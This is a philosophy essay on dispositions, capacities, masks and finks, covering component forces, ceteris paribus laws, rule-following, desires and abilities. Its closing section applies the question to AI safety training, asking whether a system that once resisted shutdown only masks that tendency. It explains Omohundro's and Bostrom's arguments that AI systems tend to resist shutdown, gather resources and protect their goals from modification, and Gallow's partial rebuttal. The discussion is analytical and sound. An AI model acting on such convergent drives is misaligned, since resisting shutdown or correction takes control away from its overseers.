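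The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright developed Mill's tendencies into a theory of *capacities*. A capacity is a stable power to contribute to an effect, even if other causes outweigh the contribution. *What Makes a Capacity a Disposition?* gives the example of gravity. A body of mass *M* has a capacity of strength $GMm/r^2$ to move a body of mass *m* at distance *r* towards itself. Cartwright argued that scientists rely on capacities whenever they use a controlled experiment to explain a situation with many causes. In the experiment, they remove the other causes to see what one cause does alone. The result is relevant outside the laboratory only if the cause has the same capacity there.

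### Five newtons up and five down

Suppose a charged ball weighs 5 newtons and a charged plate above it pulls it up with a force of 5 newtons. The total force on the ball is zero, so if it starts at rest, it stays at rest.

The plate *has* a capacity to attract the ball, and would have it even if the ball were far away. It *exercises* the capacity when it pulls on the ball. The *effect* is what the ball then does, which also depends on gravity. George Molnar distinguished exercise from effect in *Powers* (2003). He held that a manifestation is typically a contribution to an effect, and that an effect typically combines several contributions. On his view, the plate's capacity fully manifests in the upward pull, even though the ball does not move.

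If we vary the plate's charge, we can see why someone would say that the plate is still pulling. With no charge on the plate, the ball falls with an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared. If the plate pulls with 3 newtons, the acceleration drops to about 3.9, and with 4 newtons to about 2. It would be strange if the plate slowed the ball's fall at every strength up to 4.99 newtons and then did nothing at 5.

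Cartwright described an experiment in which one electron, held in place, repels another into a magnetic field. The field bends the second electron's path until it approaches the first from another side, where insulation shields it from the repulsion. With the right settings, it stops closer to the first electron than it began. She concluded that we can't identify a capacity with any particular manifestation. Schrenk, in *Can Capacities Rescue Us from Ceteris Paribus Laws?*, answers that a capacity must have at least one typical trigger and one typical manifestation, because otherwise nobody could predict anything from it. If a vase shatters and Barbara screams, her scream is not a manifestation of the vase's fragility. Similarly, the electron's return is a distant result of the repulsion, which pushed it away as usual.

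Masks can work at different points in a process. Ethanol largely prevents methanol from exercising its capacity to poison, because it acts before the body has made much of the acid that does the damage. Doctors may also give bicarbonate, which counteracts one of methanol's effects by neutralising acid the body has already made. Johnston's packed cup is somewhere in between, because a blow may break a few bonds before the packing stops the cup from deforming.

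Whether something blocks a capacity or outweighs it can also depend on how closely we look. If we put the ball inside a closed metal box, the plate outside no longer affects it, so the box seems to block the plate's pull. According to standard physics, though, the plate shifts charges in the metal until they exactly cancel its influence inside the box, so at this level of detail the box works by adding more pulls.

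In *Nature's Capacities and their Measurement* (1989), Cartwright wrote that an acid and a base destroy each other's chemical power when they mix. The mixture may be harmless, just as the ball is motionless, but neither substance has a capacity left to exercise. The ball, by contrast, falls at once if someone takes the plate away.

### Are component forces real?

Physicists call the two pulls on the ball *component forces*, and their sum the *resultant*. In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), Cartwright denied that component forces exist. The law of gravitation gives one force on the ball and Coulomb's law for electric charges gives another, but only the resultant determines how the ball moves. If the laws are about forces that actually occur, she argued, both are false. On this view no force acts on the motionless ball, and the two values of five are only steps in a calculation.

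She changed her mind more clearly about capacities than about component forces. By 1989 she was arguing at length that capacities are real. She wrote that the laws of gravity and electromagnetism are about "enduring tendencies or capacities", and she contrasted the acid and base with a particle held still by "the tug of forces in opposite directions". These remarks suggest that she had come to accept component forces as well, but in 1992 she again wrote that Coulomb's force is not the one that actually occurs, and called it a "hypothetical power hidden away in the actual force".

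Schrenk asks why adding two forces should give the right answer if neither of them is there. He points out that electrons have mass as well as charge, so two electrons always attract each other through gravity, though this attraction is roughly 10⁴² times weaker than their repulsion. If Coulomb's force occurred only when no other force did, it would never occur between electrons. Schrenk prefers to say that a force is itself a capacity to accelerate a body. On this view, both forces on the ball are fully present, and each prevents the other from producing its acceleration.

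John Earman, John Roberts and Sheldon Smith argued in 2002 that physicists can often measure component forces. For example, the total force on an object resting on a scale is zero, but the scale shows its weight. Strictly speaking, the scale measures the push between itself and the object rather than gravity, since it shows a higher number in a lift that accelerates upwards although gravity is the same. But that push is also a component force, so the example still counts against the claim that only resultant forces are real.

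Hüttemann (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics*, tries to explain contributions without treating them as extra things between a disposition and the resulting behaviour. His example is a molecule of carbon monoxide, which can rotate and can also vibrate along the line between its atoms. Physicists describe the energy of each motion as if it were the only one, using an operator called a *Hamiltonian*, and add the two:

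$$H_{\text{molecule}} = H_{\text{rotation}} + H_{\text{vibration}}$$

Spectral lines show only the energies of the whole molecule, but each motion affects those energies, and a *law of composition* states how the two combine. Hüttemann calls this *partial manifestation*. On this account, the plate contributes to the ball's behavior because its presence changes the outcome as the law for adding forces specifies. This explains why the ball hangs still without requiring us to decide whether the resultant is the only real force.

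### Laws with exceptions

If laws describe what things actually do, most of them seem to need the qualification "other things being equal". Philosophers call these *ceteris paribus laws*. Galileo's law says that a body falling from rest for time *t* covers a distance of $\tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, but a body falling through water covers less. Cartwright's example was Snell's law, which relates the angles at which light enters and leaves a boundary between two materials. Textbooks state it without qualification, although it holds only for materials with the same optical properties in every direction.

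*Ceteris paribus* sometimes means that other factors stay the same, as when an economist compares prices before and after a rise in demand. In this debate it more often means that nothing interferes. "Birds can fly" is a *ceteris paribus* law in the second sense, and nobody could list everything that might stop a bird from flying.

Earman and Roberts argued in 1999 that no one had explained what makes a law with an "other things being equal" clause true, how it avoids being empty, or how scientists could test it. They called the situation "a royal mess". "Birds can fly" is false without the clause, but adding it may make the claim mean only that birds can fly except when they can't, so that no bird unable to fly could count against it. Some critics conclude that only the strict laws of fundamental physics are laws.

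Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey tried in 1995 to give the clause some content. They compared it to a cheque. Someone who asserts a *ceteris paribus* law promises that an independent factor will explain each exception, and if there is no such factor, the cheque bounces. Leaving aside some further conditions, "other things being equal, *A*s are *B*s" requires that:

$$\forall x\,[A(x)\supset (B(x)\vee E(x))]$$

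where $E(x)$ means that some factor explains why *x* is not *B*, and that there is evidence for this factor besides the exception itself. For example, nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted. They suggested that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and then observed Neptune through a telescope. They tried the same explanation for Mercury, but nobody ever found the planet.

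The requirement rules out ad hoc excuses but still allows absurd laws. Earman and Roberts considered the claim that, other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity. A rubber ball doesn't, but its molecular structure explains why, and chemists can examine that structure independently. Gerhard Schurz showed that "if a person looks to the right, she will see a kangaroo" also meets the requirement, since whenever there is no kangaroo, something presumably explains its absence. According to Schurz, the requirement amounts to little more than the claim that whatever happens to an *A* has a cause we can identify independently, which does not connect being *A* with being *B*.

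Hüttemann therefore added that there must be evidence that *A* would be enough for *B* if nothing disturbed it. He compared Newton's first law, that a body keeps moving in a straight line unless a force acts on it, with an invented law that every body rotates unless a force acts on it. We may never see a body free of all forces, so a defender of either law could blame every exception on some force. But physicists can weaken a magnetic field around a moving charge and observe that its path gets straighter, while it comes no closer to rotating. When they can't change the disturbing factor, they can often calculate its influence, for example by working out how a comet would move if the sun had less and less mass.

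This test requires us to decide what belongs to the system and what disturbs it. For the rubber ball the decision is easy, since its molecular structure is part of the ball and we can't remove it to see whether the ball would then conduct. The test is harder to apply to birds, because there is no factor we could gradually reduce until every bird flew.

### Does the disposition hide the clause?

Another proposal is that such laws describe dispositions. Lipton (1999) argued in *All Else Being Equal* that this explains how a law can matter even if nothing behaves exactly as it describes. For example, no planet moves in a perfect ellipse, because other planets pull on it too. But if the law describes the effect the sun's attraction is disposed to have, it applies to every planet all the time. Hüttemann similarly replaced "other things being equal, all *A*s behave in this way" with "all *A*s are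 *disposed* to behave in this way". The second statement has no exceptions, because an *A* that behaves differently can still have the disposition.

Lipton also doubted that a complete list of interfering factors would turn a *ceteris paribus* law into a strict one. Two playing cards leaning against each other will stand up, other things being equal. Suppose God listed every case in which no wind or slippery table interferes. It would be true that the cards stand in all those cases, but the list would depend partly on which way the wind happens to blow. Lipton thought this made the statement an accidental truth, not a law. The cards' dispositions are more stable than the weather, so they are a better subject for a law.

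But we still have to say what something with the disposition is disposed to do, and when. Adding a normal-conditions clause did not solve this problem for fragility. Lipton called it "Hume's revenge", because followers of Hume could say that mentioning a disposition had achieved nothing.

Schrenk made the objection more precise with Coulomb's law. Suppose a charge has the capacity to exert a certain force on another charge at a given distance. If it always exerts that force, we can state the law without mentioning a capacity. If other causes can prevent it from doing so, the charge has the capacity to exert the force *other things being equal*. The same qualification applies if we treat the force as a capacity to accelerate a body, since the body will accelerate by the stated amount only if no other force interferes.

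Lipton answered that "fragile" may get its meaning partly from examples. People could refer to water before they knew its chemical composition by pointing to samples and meaning whatever stuff those were. Perhaps they can refer to a disposition in the same way, without listing the conditions in which it shows itself. This is plausible for charge, which seems to be the same property in all electrons, but less plausible for fragility, since a wine glass and a house of cards have little in common physically.

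Hüttemann responded by replacing the condition "if nothing interferes" with "if the system is on its own". The first condition is nearly empty, because a factor counts as interfering only if it disrupts the behaviour. The second excludes all other factors, whether or not they would interfere, so it has a definite meaning. A system may never be isolated, but laws of composition connect what it would do alone with what it does when other things act on it. These laws imply that an upward pull that would have moved the ball leaves it motionless when gravity is equally strong.

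This seems to solve the problem for forces. An electron's charge can be isolated from its mass only on paper, but Hüttemann allows for that, since a molecule's rotation and vibration are not separate objects either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further difficulty for anyone who thinks that *every* law describes dispositions. The law of composition would then describe a disposition too, and we would need another law to describe what happens when that disposition is not manifested. Hüttemann can avoid this regress by treating laws of composition as strict laws of a different sort.

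His answer works much less well for ordinary dispositions. A completely isolated log won't burn because it has no oxygen, and a completely isolated irascible man would die before he could lose his temper. Isolation removes the things a disposition needs along with the things that interfere with it, and we can't put back only the things it needs unless we already know which they are. Hüttemann acknowledges that biology and chemistry probably lack strict laws of composition, although he thinks local rules about how causes combine might be enough. But there are no obvious rules for combining a man's irascibility with his belief that anger is a sin.

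Schrenk also notes that most things can lose their dispositions. The law "Haemoglobin binds oxygen, other things being equal" needs its qualifying clause to cover two cases. Damaged haemoglobin may no longer have the capacity to bind oxygen, and intact haemoglobin may have the capacity but fail to bind oxygen because there is too much carbon monoxide around. Even if treating the law as a claim about haemoglobin's disposition took care of the second case, the law would still need the clause for the first, because damaged haemoglobin may have lost that disposition.

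### Antidotes and necessary laws

Some powers theorists hold that laws follow from what properties such as mass and charge essentially are, a view known as *dispositional essentialism*. Bird and Brian Ellis defended a strong version, on which a disposition and its stimulus make the response *necessary*. With *D* for having the disposition, *S* for the stimulus and *R* for the response:

$$\Box\,[(D\wedge S)\supset R]$$

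In *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, Schrenk pointed out that this conflicts with Bird's own examples. In Bird's uranium pile, the boron rods prevent the chain reaction even though the disposition and the stimulus are both present, so the two together do not make the response necessary. Bird had even written that "A causal chain can always be interfered with". Schrenk found it ironic that antidotes, often used to argue that dispositions are basic, also threatened this theory about them.

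He suggested a reply on the essentialists' behalf. They can add a condition *C*, that nothing interferes:

$$\Box\,[(D\wedge S\wedge C)\supset R]$$

Martin objects that such a condition is circular. A definition cannot be circular, but essentialists are not trying to define dispositions, so they can accept the circularity. Like one of Carnap's reduction sentences, the formula gives only part of the meaning of *D*. Essentialists can add further sentences for cases in which something interferes and the response is different.

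Schrenk still doubted whether the connection should be called necessary. If electrons are necessarily negative, an electron stays negative whatever else is true, such as when it is in a magnetic field or next to a neutron. But adding boron rods to the uranium pile changes the outcome, and *C* saves the formula only by excluding them. *C* also has to cover every place from which something could interfere in time, even if the place is empty. The supposed necessity then connects the response with the state of a whole region, of which the disposition is only a small part.

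Bird replied by limiting the strict version to fundamental properties. He argued that these have no finks, although he conceded that they might have antidotes. The distinction between exercise and effect could help him. If the manifestation of charge is a pull and not a movement, the motionless ball is not an exception, because the plate pulls on it with the full 5 newtons. In the uranium pile, nuclei still release neutrons when they split, but the boron absorbs many of them before they can split other nuclei. An essentialist could say that each nucleus exercises its own dispositions as usual, but the pile's disposition to undergo a chain reaction would still have exceptions.

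## Can a thing mask its own disposition?

In Bird's example, the boron rods are separate from the uranium whose chain reaction they stop. But engineers could build the rods into the pile, so that the pile stopped its own reaction. Handfield and Bird (2007) pointed out in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* that whether such a pile is still disposed to melt down depends on what we count as the pile.

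If the pile is only the uranium, it is disposed to melt down the whole time, because the rods don't change its atoms. The pile could instead be the uranium together with the raised rods. It would then melt down if the rods stayed up, but a fail-safe mechanism drops them when the radiation rises. Because the mechanism rearranges the pile's own parts, this larger pile's disposition to melt down is finkish. If the pile also includes the mechanism, and the mechanism works, Handfield and Bird say the whole system is not disposed to melt down.

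*On Dispositional Masks* distinguishes a glass from the object made up of the glass and its bubble wrap. The glass is disposed to break when dropped, but the wrapped bundle is not. A thing and its parts can have different dispositions, so this is not very puzzling. It is harder to decide what to say when the fink or mask is intrinsic to the thing whose disposition is in question.

### Every duplicate has the blocker too

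The main argument that a packed cup is fragile is that an exact duplicate without packing is fragile. Handfield and Bird changed Lewis's sorcerer story so that this argument no longer applies. Their sorcerer enchants the glass in advance, giving it an extra intrinsic property that would make it lose its weak bonds if anything struck it. Until it is struck, the glass keeps the molecular structure of an ordinary glass. Any exact duplicate is enchanted too, so we can't point to one that is plainly fragile.

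Handfield's *Unfinkable dispositions* describes Choi's suggestion that people use two tests to decide whether a thing has a disposition. The first is whether the thing would respond to the stimulus, and the second is whether some possible duplicate, under the same laws of nature, clearly has the disposition. The packed cup passes the second test, but the enchanted glass fails both. Handfield and Bird concluded that the enchanted glass is not fragile, and Choi said the same of a similar glass.

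Lauren Ashwell used duplicates to argue that things can mask their own dispositions. She imagined a sour fruit that would not taste sour to anyone who bit into it, because it contains Miraculin, a protein that makes sour things taste sweet. She then supposed that someone has a spray that would stop the protein from affecting the taster's tongue. In that case the fruit would taste sour, and it seems to be disposed to do so. The spray is not part of the fruit, so an exact duplicate with no spray nearby should have the same disposition, even though the protein would hide it.

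People who deny that a thing can mask its own disposition have two replies to this example, and both have problems. They could say that only the fruit near the spray is disposed to taste sour. But then such dispositions depend on a thing's surroundings, so a packed cup might not be fragile even though its unpacked duplicate is. Or they could say that neither fruit is disposed to taste sour and that the spray produces a mimic. This is not very plausible, because with the spray the fruit tastes sour in the ordinary way, through its own acid.

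### The tricky triangle

Choi arrived at his view while trying to distinguish dispositions from properties such as shape, which philosophers call *categorical*. Being triangular does not seem to involve being ready to respond to anything. But Mellor had pointed out that being triangular also supports a conditional, since if someone correctly counted a triangle's corners, the result would be three.

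Choi replied with a tricky triangle, made of a strange substance that turns rectangular as soon as anyone starts counting its corners. The count would be four, without any outside interference, yet the thing is obviously triangular before anyone counts. Choi compared it with a glass that has the microstructure of a fragile glass but would itself get rid of that structure if struck. He thought this glass was not fragile. Handfield took the contrast to be general, so that a triangular thing can have an intrinsic fink for its triangularity but a fragile thing can't have one for its fragility.

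Handfield offered this as a claim about when people call a property dispositional. On his account, calling a glass fragile comments on its entire intrinsic state, which an enchantment changes. He thought the same held for dispositions that depend partly on surroundings, such as vulnerability. Suppose a sorcerer enchants an unarmoured soldier so that he would grow scales before any blow could land. Handfield found it obvious that the soldier is no longer vulnerable.

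This seems right about the soldier, since people who ask whether he is vulnerable want to know how much danger he is in overall. Handfield's treatment of weight is less convincing. He imagined an object with a built-in jet engine that switches on whenever someone weighs it, so the scale gives a false reading. The object's weight seems unaffected, so the case looks like a counterexample. Handfield replied that weight in the ordinary sense must then be categorical. He may be right about weight, but if a property counts as categorical whenever it survives an intrinsic fink, no example could refute his claim.

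Johnston's shy chameleon raises the same problem. It blushes red when the light comes on. The chameleon itself causes the blush, so one of the best-known finks in the literature is intrinsic, as Ashwell and Randolph Clarke both noticed. Anyone who thinks that being green is a disposition to look green, and agrees that the chameleon is green in the dark, has to accept that some dispositions have intrinsic finks.

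Handfield and Bird extended the view to masks with an example about milk. Joon is lactose intolerant because his body doesn't make lactase, the enzyme that breaks lactose down. When he adds lactase to a milky drink, it masks his intolerance. Jim's body makes lactase, which breaks down lactose in his gut in the same way. But nobody would say that Jim is lactose intolerant too and that his own lactase masks the intolerance.

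Jim's case shows that an internal process can prevent a reaction without masking a disposition to have it, but not that internal processes never mask dispositions. There was never any reason to think Jim was lactose intolerant, but there is some reason to think the enchanted glass is fragile, because it has the same weak bonds as other glasses.

Bird's example of the irascible man who bites his tongue is also hard to fit into this view. Bird had counted him as still irascible, but the man's belief that anger is a sin is as much a part of him as the lactase is of Jim, so the 2007 argument implies that he is not irascible, at least if he keeps the belief for good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists an unpublished manuscript by Bird among the criticisms of the view, along with work by Clarke, Fara, Ashwell, Anthony Everett, Simon Kittle and Matthew Tugby, so he may have changed his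 mind again.

### Following a rule

Handfield and Bird were mainly interested in what it is to follow a rule. Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, had asked what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus". In Handfield and Bird's version, Don means addition, while Van means *quus*, which gives the same result as addition if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If neither has yet dealt with larger numbers, all their answers agree. It is natural to say that they still differ in their dispositions, because if someone asked them for 68 plus 57, Don would answer 125 and Van would answer 5.

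Kripke objected to the view that a person's dispositions determine which rule he is following, because people make mistakes. Suppose a man would answer 456 if asked for 189 plus 277, which is 466. On the simple conditional analysis, he is disposed to answer 456, so the view implies that he is correctly following some strange rule rather than making a mistake. Kripke also pointed out that some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. Martin and John Heil replied that the simple analysis is false, because a person can be disposed to give the right answer even when a fink or a mask stops him from giving it.

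Handfield and Bird accepted this reply for someone who forgets to carry a digit because of a loud noise. But they also imagined Saul, who works in perfect silence with plenty of paper and coffee, and who still loses concentration and gets the sum wrong. His poor memory is part of him, and he will always have it. Some sums would also take him more than 200 years, longer than he will live. They concluded that he is not disposed to give the right answers to these sums.

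Handfield and Bird also considered, for the sake of argument, what would follow if Saul were disposed to answer 466. His poor memory would also dispose him to answer 456. If following a rule just means being disposed to give the answers that fit it, he would be following two incompatible rules. Martin and Heil would then have to explain why one disposition settles what he means by "plus" and the other only interferes. Handfield and Bird called this the *privileging problem*.

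A pocket calculator can't add numbers with more than ten digits, but only because its display and memory are too small. Perhaps the processor does the adding, and the other parts mask its disposition to add longer numbers. But the processor may add one pair of digits at a time and need the memory to combine these steps into a sum. In that case, the processor alone may not be disposed to add long numbers at all. We also need a reason to treat the processor alone, rather than the processor and memory together, as the part that determines what the calculator is disposed to do.

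Handfield and Bird thought that there might be an answer, perhaps based on the evolved functions of parts of the brain, but that nobody had given it yet. The problem applies to temperament as well as rules. If we say that the irascible man's belief masks his temper, we need a reason not to say instead that he is calm and that his temper occasionally masks his calm.

### Opposite dispositions

Lewis found it surprising that one thing could have opposite dispositions, but he saw nothing wrong with it. In *Finkish Dispositions* he imagined a glass with two intrinsic properties, *B* and *B\**. If the glass were struck, *B* would help cause it to break, but *B\** would remove *B*. Under his reformed analysis, we find out whether the glass is disposed to break by supposing that it keeps *B* after the blow. It would then break, so it is disposed to break. But if we suppose that it keeps *B\**, it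 would lose *B* and survive, so it is also disposed not to break.

His reformed analysis treats intrinsic masks differently. Imagine a glass with weak bonds and an internal scaffold that stops it from deforming. If the glass were struck and kept its weak bonds, the scaffold would still keep it from breaking. The analysis therefore implies that this glass is not disposed to break when struck, although the enchanted glass is. It is hard to see why it should matter so much whether the bonds are removed or their effect is blocked.

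*Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (Kittle, 2015) describes more everyday examples from Clarke. In one, a strong man acquires an intrinsic property that saps his strength whenever he touches something heavy. Clarke thought the man is still strong until he touches it. Clarke also recalled playing American football when he was eight or nine. He broke free of the defenders and ran for the goal, but dropped the ball. Clarke thought that he had the power to score and that his tendency to drop the ball masked it.

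In a 2012 reply, Choi argued that this kind of reasoning leads to absurd dispositions. Aluminium has the kind of microstructure that disposes metals to rust, but when it meets oxygen and moisture, a dense skin of aluminium oxide forms and protects the rest. If the strong man is strong because he has the right muscles, then aluminium should be disposed to rust because it has the right microstructure. Similarly, a healthy bird should be disposed to fall out of the sky because it is heavy enough to fall, and its ability to fly would merely mask that disposition.

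The bird is a less clear case, because it has to keep working to stay in the air. Tugby concluded that it is in some sense disposed to fall, much as Mill said that a balloon tends to fall. The aluminium is a better example for Choi. Clarke replied that some internal blockers mask a disposition while others remove it, but Choi asked for a principle for distinguishing the two kinds.

Kittle proposed one. He argued first that to identify a disposition, we need to know the circumstances as well as the stimulus and the response. A metallurgist who tests rods at 10 to 20 kelvin may say that one is disposed to break when dropped, and then deny this in her kitchen. She hasn't changed her mind, because she is talking about two different dispositions. Likewise, a bird may be disposed to fall in a vacuum, or at a height of 10 to 20 kilometres, but not in ordinary air.

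Kittle also argued that dispositions differ in how reliably they have to show themselves. If a bird must fly in at least 90% of the relevant cases to count as disposed to fly, then it can't also be disposed to fall in the same circumstances unless falling in 10% or less is enough to count. But a boy might count as disposed to score if he would succeed in 30% of his runs, and as disposed to drop the ball if he would drop it in 20%. He could easily have both dispositions, and one could sometimes interfere with the other. Kittle suggested that opposite dispositions are absurd if both have to be highly reliable and the circumstances for one are the same as, or fall entirely within, those for the other.

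In *Against Intrinsic Interferers*, Choi (2017) replied that Kittle had not found a principled distinction. *On Dispositional Masks* reports that Choi also offered a simpler description of the football game. When a fair coin lands heads, nothing has masked its disposition to land tails, because it was only disposed to land tails half the time. Likewise, the boy had some chance of scoring on each run, and this time he didn't score.

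That seems a better description of the game. It also shows that Kittle's proposal helps little with Clarke's strong man, who always loses his strength when he touches a heavy object. He would not lift such an object in any of the cases, so he would not count as disposed to lift one even by a very low standard. Kittle would have to choose circumstances in which the fink is not working, and his principle includes no rule for when that is allowed.

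### The robot and its modulator

Tugby's example is a robot that carries enough charge to kill a person but has a charge modulator that disconnects the battery on contact, so people can touch it safely. If a technician detached the modulator and changed nothing else, the robot would clearly be disposed to electrocute people. Tugby argued that the robot must have had this disposition all along. Detaching the modulator would add nothing to the robot, and Tugby thought the mere absence of a modulator could not give it a new disposition.

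Tugby concluded that a thing has a disposition despite an intrinsic fink if it has a part that people would ordinarily think gives it the disposition, and if someone could remove the fink without making any positive change to the rest of the thing. The robot meets both conditions, but he argued that aluminium does not, because a metal that did not form the oxide skin would no longer be aluminium.

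The argument assumes that an absence can't help give a thing a disposition, an assumption Lewis rejected. On his view, the robot's new causal basis could be its charge together with its lack of a modulator. Tugby's treatment of aluminium is also doubtful. A little mercury on the metal prevents the oxide skin from forming a lasting barrier, and the aluminium underneath corrodes quickly, although most of the piece is still aluminium. So it seems possible to disable the protection without turning the whole piece into another material.

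Even so, Tugby's conditions match what people usually want to know about such a machine. A technician about to work on the modulator needs to be told that the robot is dangerous, while someone who only wants to walk past can be told that it is safe to touch. Neither would be wrong about what the robot would do with or without the modulator.

### Desires that never win

The dispute matters more for minds, because philosophers often use dispositions to say what mental states are. Ashwell (2014) notes that on one popular view, desires essentially involve dispositions to act. Suppose Nora wants to tell her brother what she thinks of him, but wants even more to keep the peace, so she never does. If the stronger desire removes her disposition to tell him, then on this view she doesn't want to tell him at all, which seems false.

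In her thesis *Desires and Dispositions* (2009), Ashwell argued that philosophers had overlooked conflicts of this kind because they concentrated on beliefs. People who notice that two of their beliefs conflict usually try to give one up, but they often keep conflicting desires. In *Conflicts of Desire* (2017), she added that people feel their conflicting desires pulling them in different directions, and took this as evidence that their dispositions to act conflict too.

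Choi could reply that Nora is disposed to tell her brother *when it would not start a quarrel*. This distinguishes her from a sister who has no complaint about him and would say nothing even then. So someone who rejects intrinsic masks can still describe the difference between the two women. But Nora's desire also affects her while the stronger desire is in place. She rehearses the speech in her head and is pleased when an aunt says it for her. These effects are rather like the plate's pull on the charged ball, which is there even when the ball doesn't move.

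The comparison also shows a limit of Ashwell's argument. A desire usually shows itself in many ways, and a stronger desire may block only some of them. If it blocked all of them, including the daydreams and the feeling of being torn, we could no longer appeal to the experience of conflict. Nora's weaker desire would then be much more like the fragility of the enchanted glass, and people would presumably disagree about whether she still had it.

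### Masked abilities

Intrinsic blockers also matter for free will. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, explains that many people think acting freely requires being able to do otherwise. If the past and the laws of nature settle everything people do, it can seem that nobody is ever able to do otherwise. Fara, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Smith replied that abilities are dispositions, or at least closely related to them. A thing can have a disposition even when it is already settled that the disposition won't show, so perhaps a person can have an unused ability in the same way.

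This reply is less secure if what prevented the action was inside the person. Handfield mentions in *Unfinkable dispositions* that he and Daniel Cohen used the case against intrinsic finks to argue that Smith's account of moral responsibility fails. They thought such an account would need to appeal to categorical properties instead. Suppose a man resolves not to eat a cake but gives in to a craving. We want to say he could have resisted, unlike someone with a real compulsion. But if an internal blocker always removes the disposition it blocks, his craving may have removed his disposition to resist, and it is no longer clear how he differs from someone with a compulsion.

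Fara proposed that a temporary internal blocker masks a disposition but a permanent one removes it. Handfield and Bird discuss his example of a person who gets a stomach ache from lemons. If the person drinks milk first, he can eat a lemon without pain, but Fara thought he would still have the disposition. He would lose it if he had an operation that permanently improved his digestion.

Handfield and Bird doubted that the milk is intrinsic to the person just because it is inside him, since a man can be inside his office without being one of its intrinsic features. But they were willing to accept Fara's distinction, because it left most of their argument about rules intact. Saul may still be disposed to get his sums right if he gets them wrong because he is drunk, but he isn't if the cause is a permanently bad memory.

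### What if the blocker is there in every case?

For Jaster, having an ability is a matter of succeeding in a large enough proportion of possible situations. This resembles the proportion analysis of dispositions, which handles packing by including many cases in which the glass is not packed. To see what it implies about intrinsic blockers, let *u* be the proportion of cases in which a thing would respond without the blocker, and let *q* be the proportion in which the blocker is present. If the blocker always works and is spread evenly over the cases, the thing responds in this proportion of them:

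$$u(1-q)$$

Suppose an unprotected glass would break in 80% of the cases in which something strikes it. Packing the glass in 5% of the cases would lower this only to 76%. But an enchantment is part of the glass, so if we keep the glass's intrinsic properties the same in every case, *q* is 1 and the glass never breaks. Weighting some cases more heavily won't help, because the result is the same in all of them. The enchanted glass would be no more disposed to break than a steel cup that could withstand every blow.

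We could let the enchantment vary between cases, as we do with packing. If it were present in half of the cases, the glass would break in 40% of them all. But then we would have to explain why we vary the enchantment and not the bonds between the glass's molecules. If we also varied the bonds, a steel cup would break in some cases. This is the privileging problem again, since we have to decide which of the thing's own properties to keep fixed.

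For some abilities, people are happy either to let a person's internal properties vary or to hold them fixed. Jaster remarks that some people can do a handstand but very few can do it while drunk. We can say that a drunk gymnast can do a handstand, because she usually succeeds when sober. We can also say that she can't do one now, because we are considering only cases in which she is drunk. Jaster's distinction between general and specific abilities seems to fit this well. But there is no agreed way to decide which internal properties may vary when we call something "fragile" or someone "irascible".

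### Which blockers leave the disposition in place?

Fara's answer is, in effect, to vary an object's temporary properties and keep its permanent ones. He used it to explain why a brick is not disposed to roll down a hill, even though one might describe it as a ball whose disposition to roll is masked by the material around it. Fara replied that this material is a permanent part of the brick. Choi then imagined a brick that regularly changes from a block into a ball and back. Its corners are only temporary, but it still isn't disposed to roll while it has them.

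Another problem with permanence is that it depends on what will happen later. Suppose two men have identical operations that stop lemons from giving them stomach aches. A surgeon will reverse one of the operations next year, but today the men are exact duplicates. On Fara's view, it seems that only the man whose operation will be reversed is still disposed to get the stomach ache. It is hard to believe that next year's surgery could make such a difference to what the men are like now. A permanent external mask doesn't remove a disposition either, since a glass that stays in its packing forever is still fragile.

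Whether a blocker was there from the start doesn't settle whether the disposition is still there. If it did, that would explain why the enchanted glass seems closer to being fragile than Jim seems to being lactose intolerant. But suppose that Joon has a treatment at thirty that makes his body produce lactase for the rest of his life. He would no longer be lactose intolerant, although he acquired the blocker late. Similarly, a glass that was enchanted from the beginning could be an exact duplicate of one that a sorcerer enchanted yesterday, and it would be strange if only the second were fragile. A blocker that arrived late may still be easier to remove.

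Whether we can separate the blocker from the rest of the thing seems more relevant. It explains why the uranium is disposed to melt down even when the whole reactor is not, and why people might call the robot dangerous despite its modulator. It also partly explains why temporary blockers seem different from permanent ones. Once the alcohol leaves the drinker's body, he can add again without relearning arithmetic.

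But separability also has limits. Ashwell noted that the protein in her fruit might have two roles, so that removing it would also change whatever makes the fruit sour. Even if the blocker can be separated from the rest, what remains may be unable to give the response. Handfield and Bird pointed out that a person, rather than a part of the brain, answers questions, so finding a suitable disposition in such a part would not be enough to show that the person has it.

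The irascible man is difficult for both reasons. His belief that anger is a sin may also affect what he notices, what he takes as an insult and whose company he keeps. If he lost the belief, all of these might change, and it would be hard to tell whether his bad temper had been there all along or had developed afterwards. If losing the belief would leave him otherwise much the same, and he would lose his temper at the next insult, there is a good case for calling him irascible now. The case is weaker the more the rest of him would have to change first, and there may be no exact line between an irascible man who controls himself and a calm one.

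## Does safety training remove a drive or mask it?

For example, if an AI system used to resist shutdown and complies after safety training, it may have lost the tendency to resist, or it may still have the tendency and not show it. Theories of dispositions disagree about which description is right, and the answer also depends on which part of the system we are asking about.

### Drives that suit almost any goal

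AI systems with very different goals could develop some of the same tendencies. A system that proves theorems and one that runs a warehouse might both do better with more computing power, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off. Each therefore has a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown, even if nobody gave it those aims. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called such tendencies "drives" and argued that they will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. He also included the tendencies of systems to improve themselves and to protect their goals from modification.

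The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general idea *instrumental convergence*. He argued that some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. A *convergent drive* is a tendency to pursue such an aim.

Bostrom thought the word "drive" could mislead, because it suggests an inner urge that willpower sometimes resists. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, but we wouldn't normally call that a drive. Similarly, an AI system might resist shutdown only because it works out that being shut down would keep it from reaching its goal. Training it to comply might leave the goal and the reasoning in place, so it could reach the same conclusion again.

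We also can't assume that every capable system has such a drive. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to work out what rational agents would tend to choose if their basic desires were random. He found biases towards preserving one's desires, leaving less to chance and keeping more choices open later, but none towards the other goals on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation. This weakens the general argument for expecting systems to resist shutdown, but it doesn't make resistance unlikely, because avoiding shutdown may often keep choices open.

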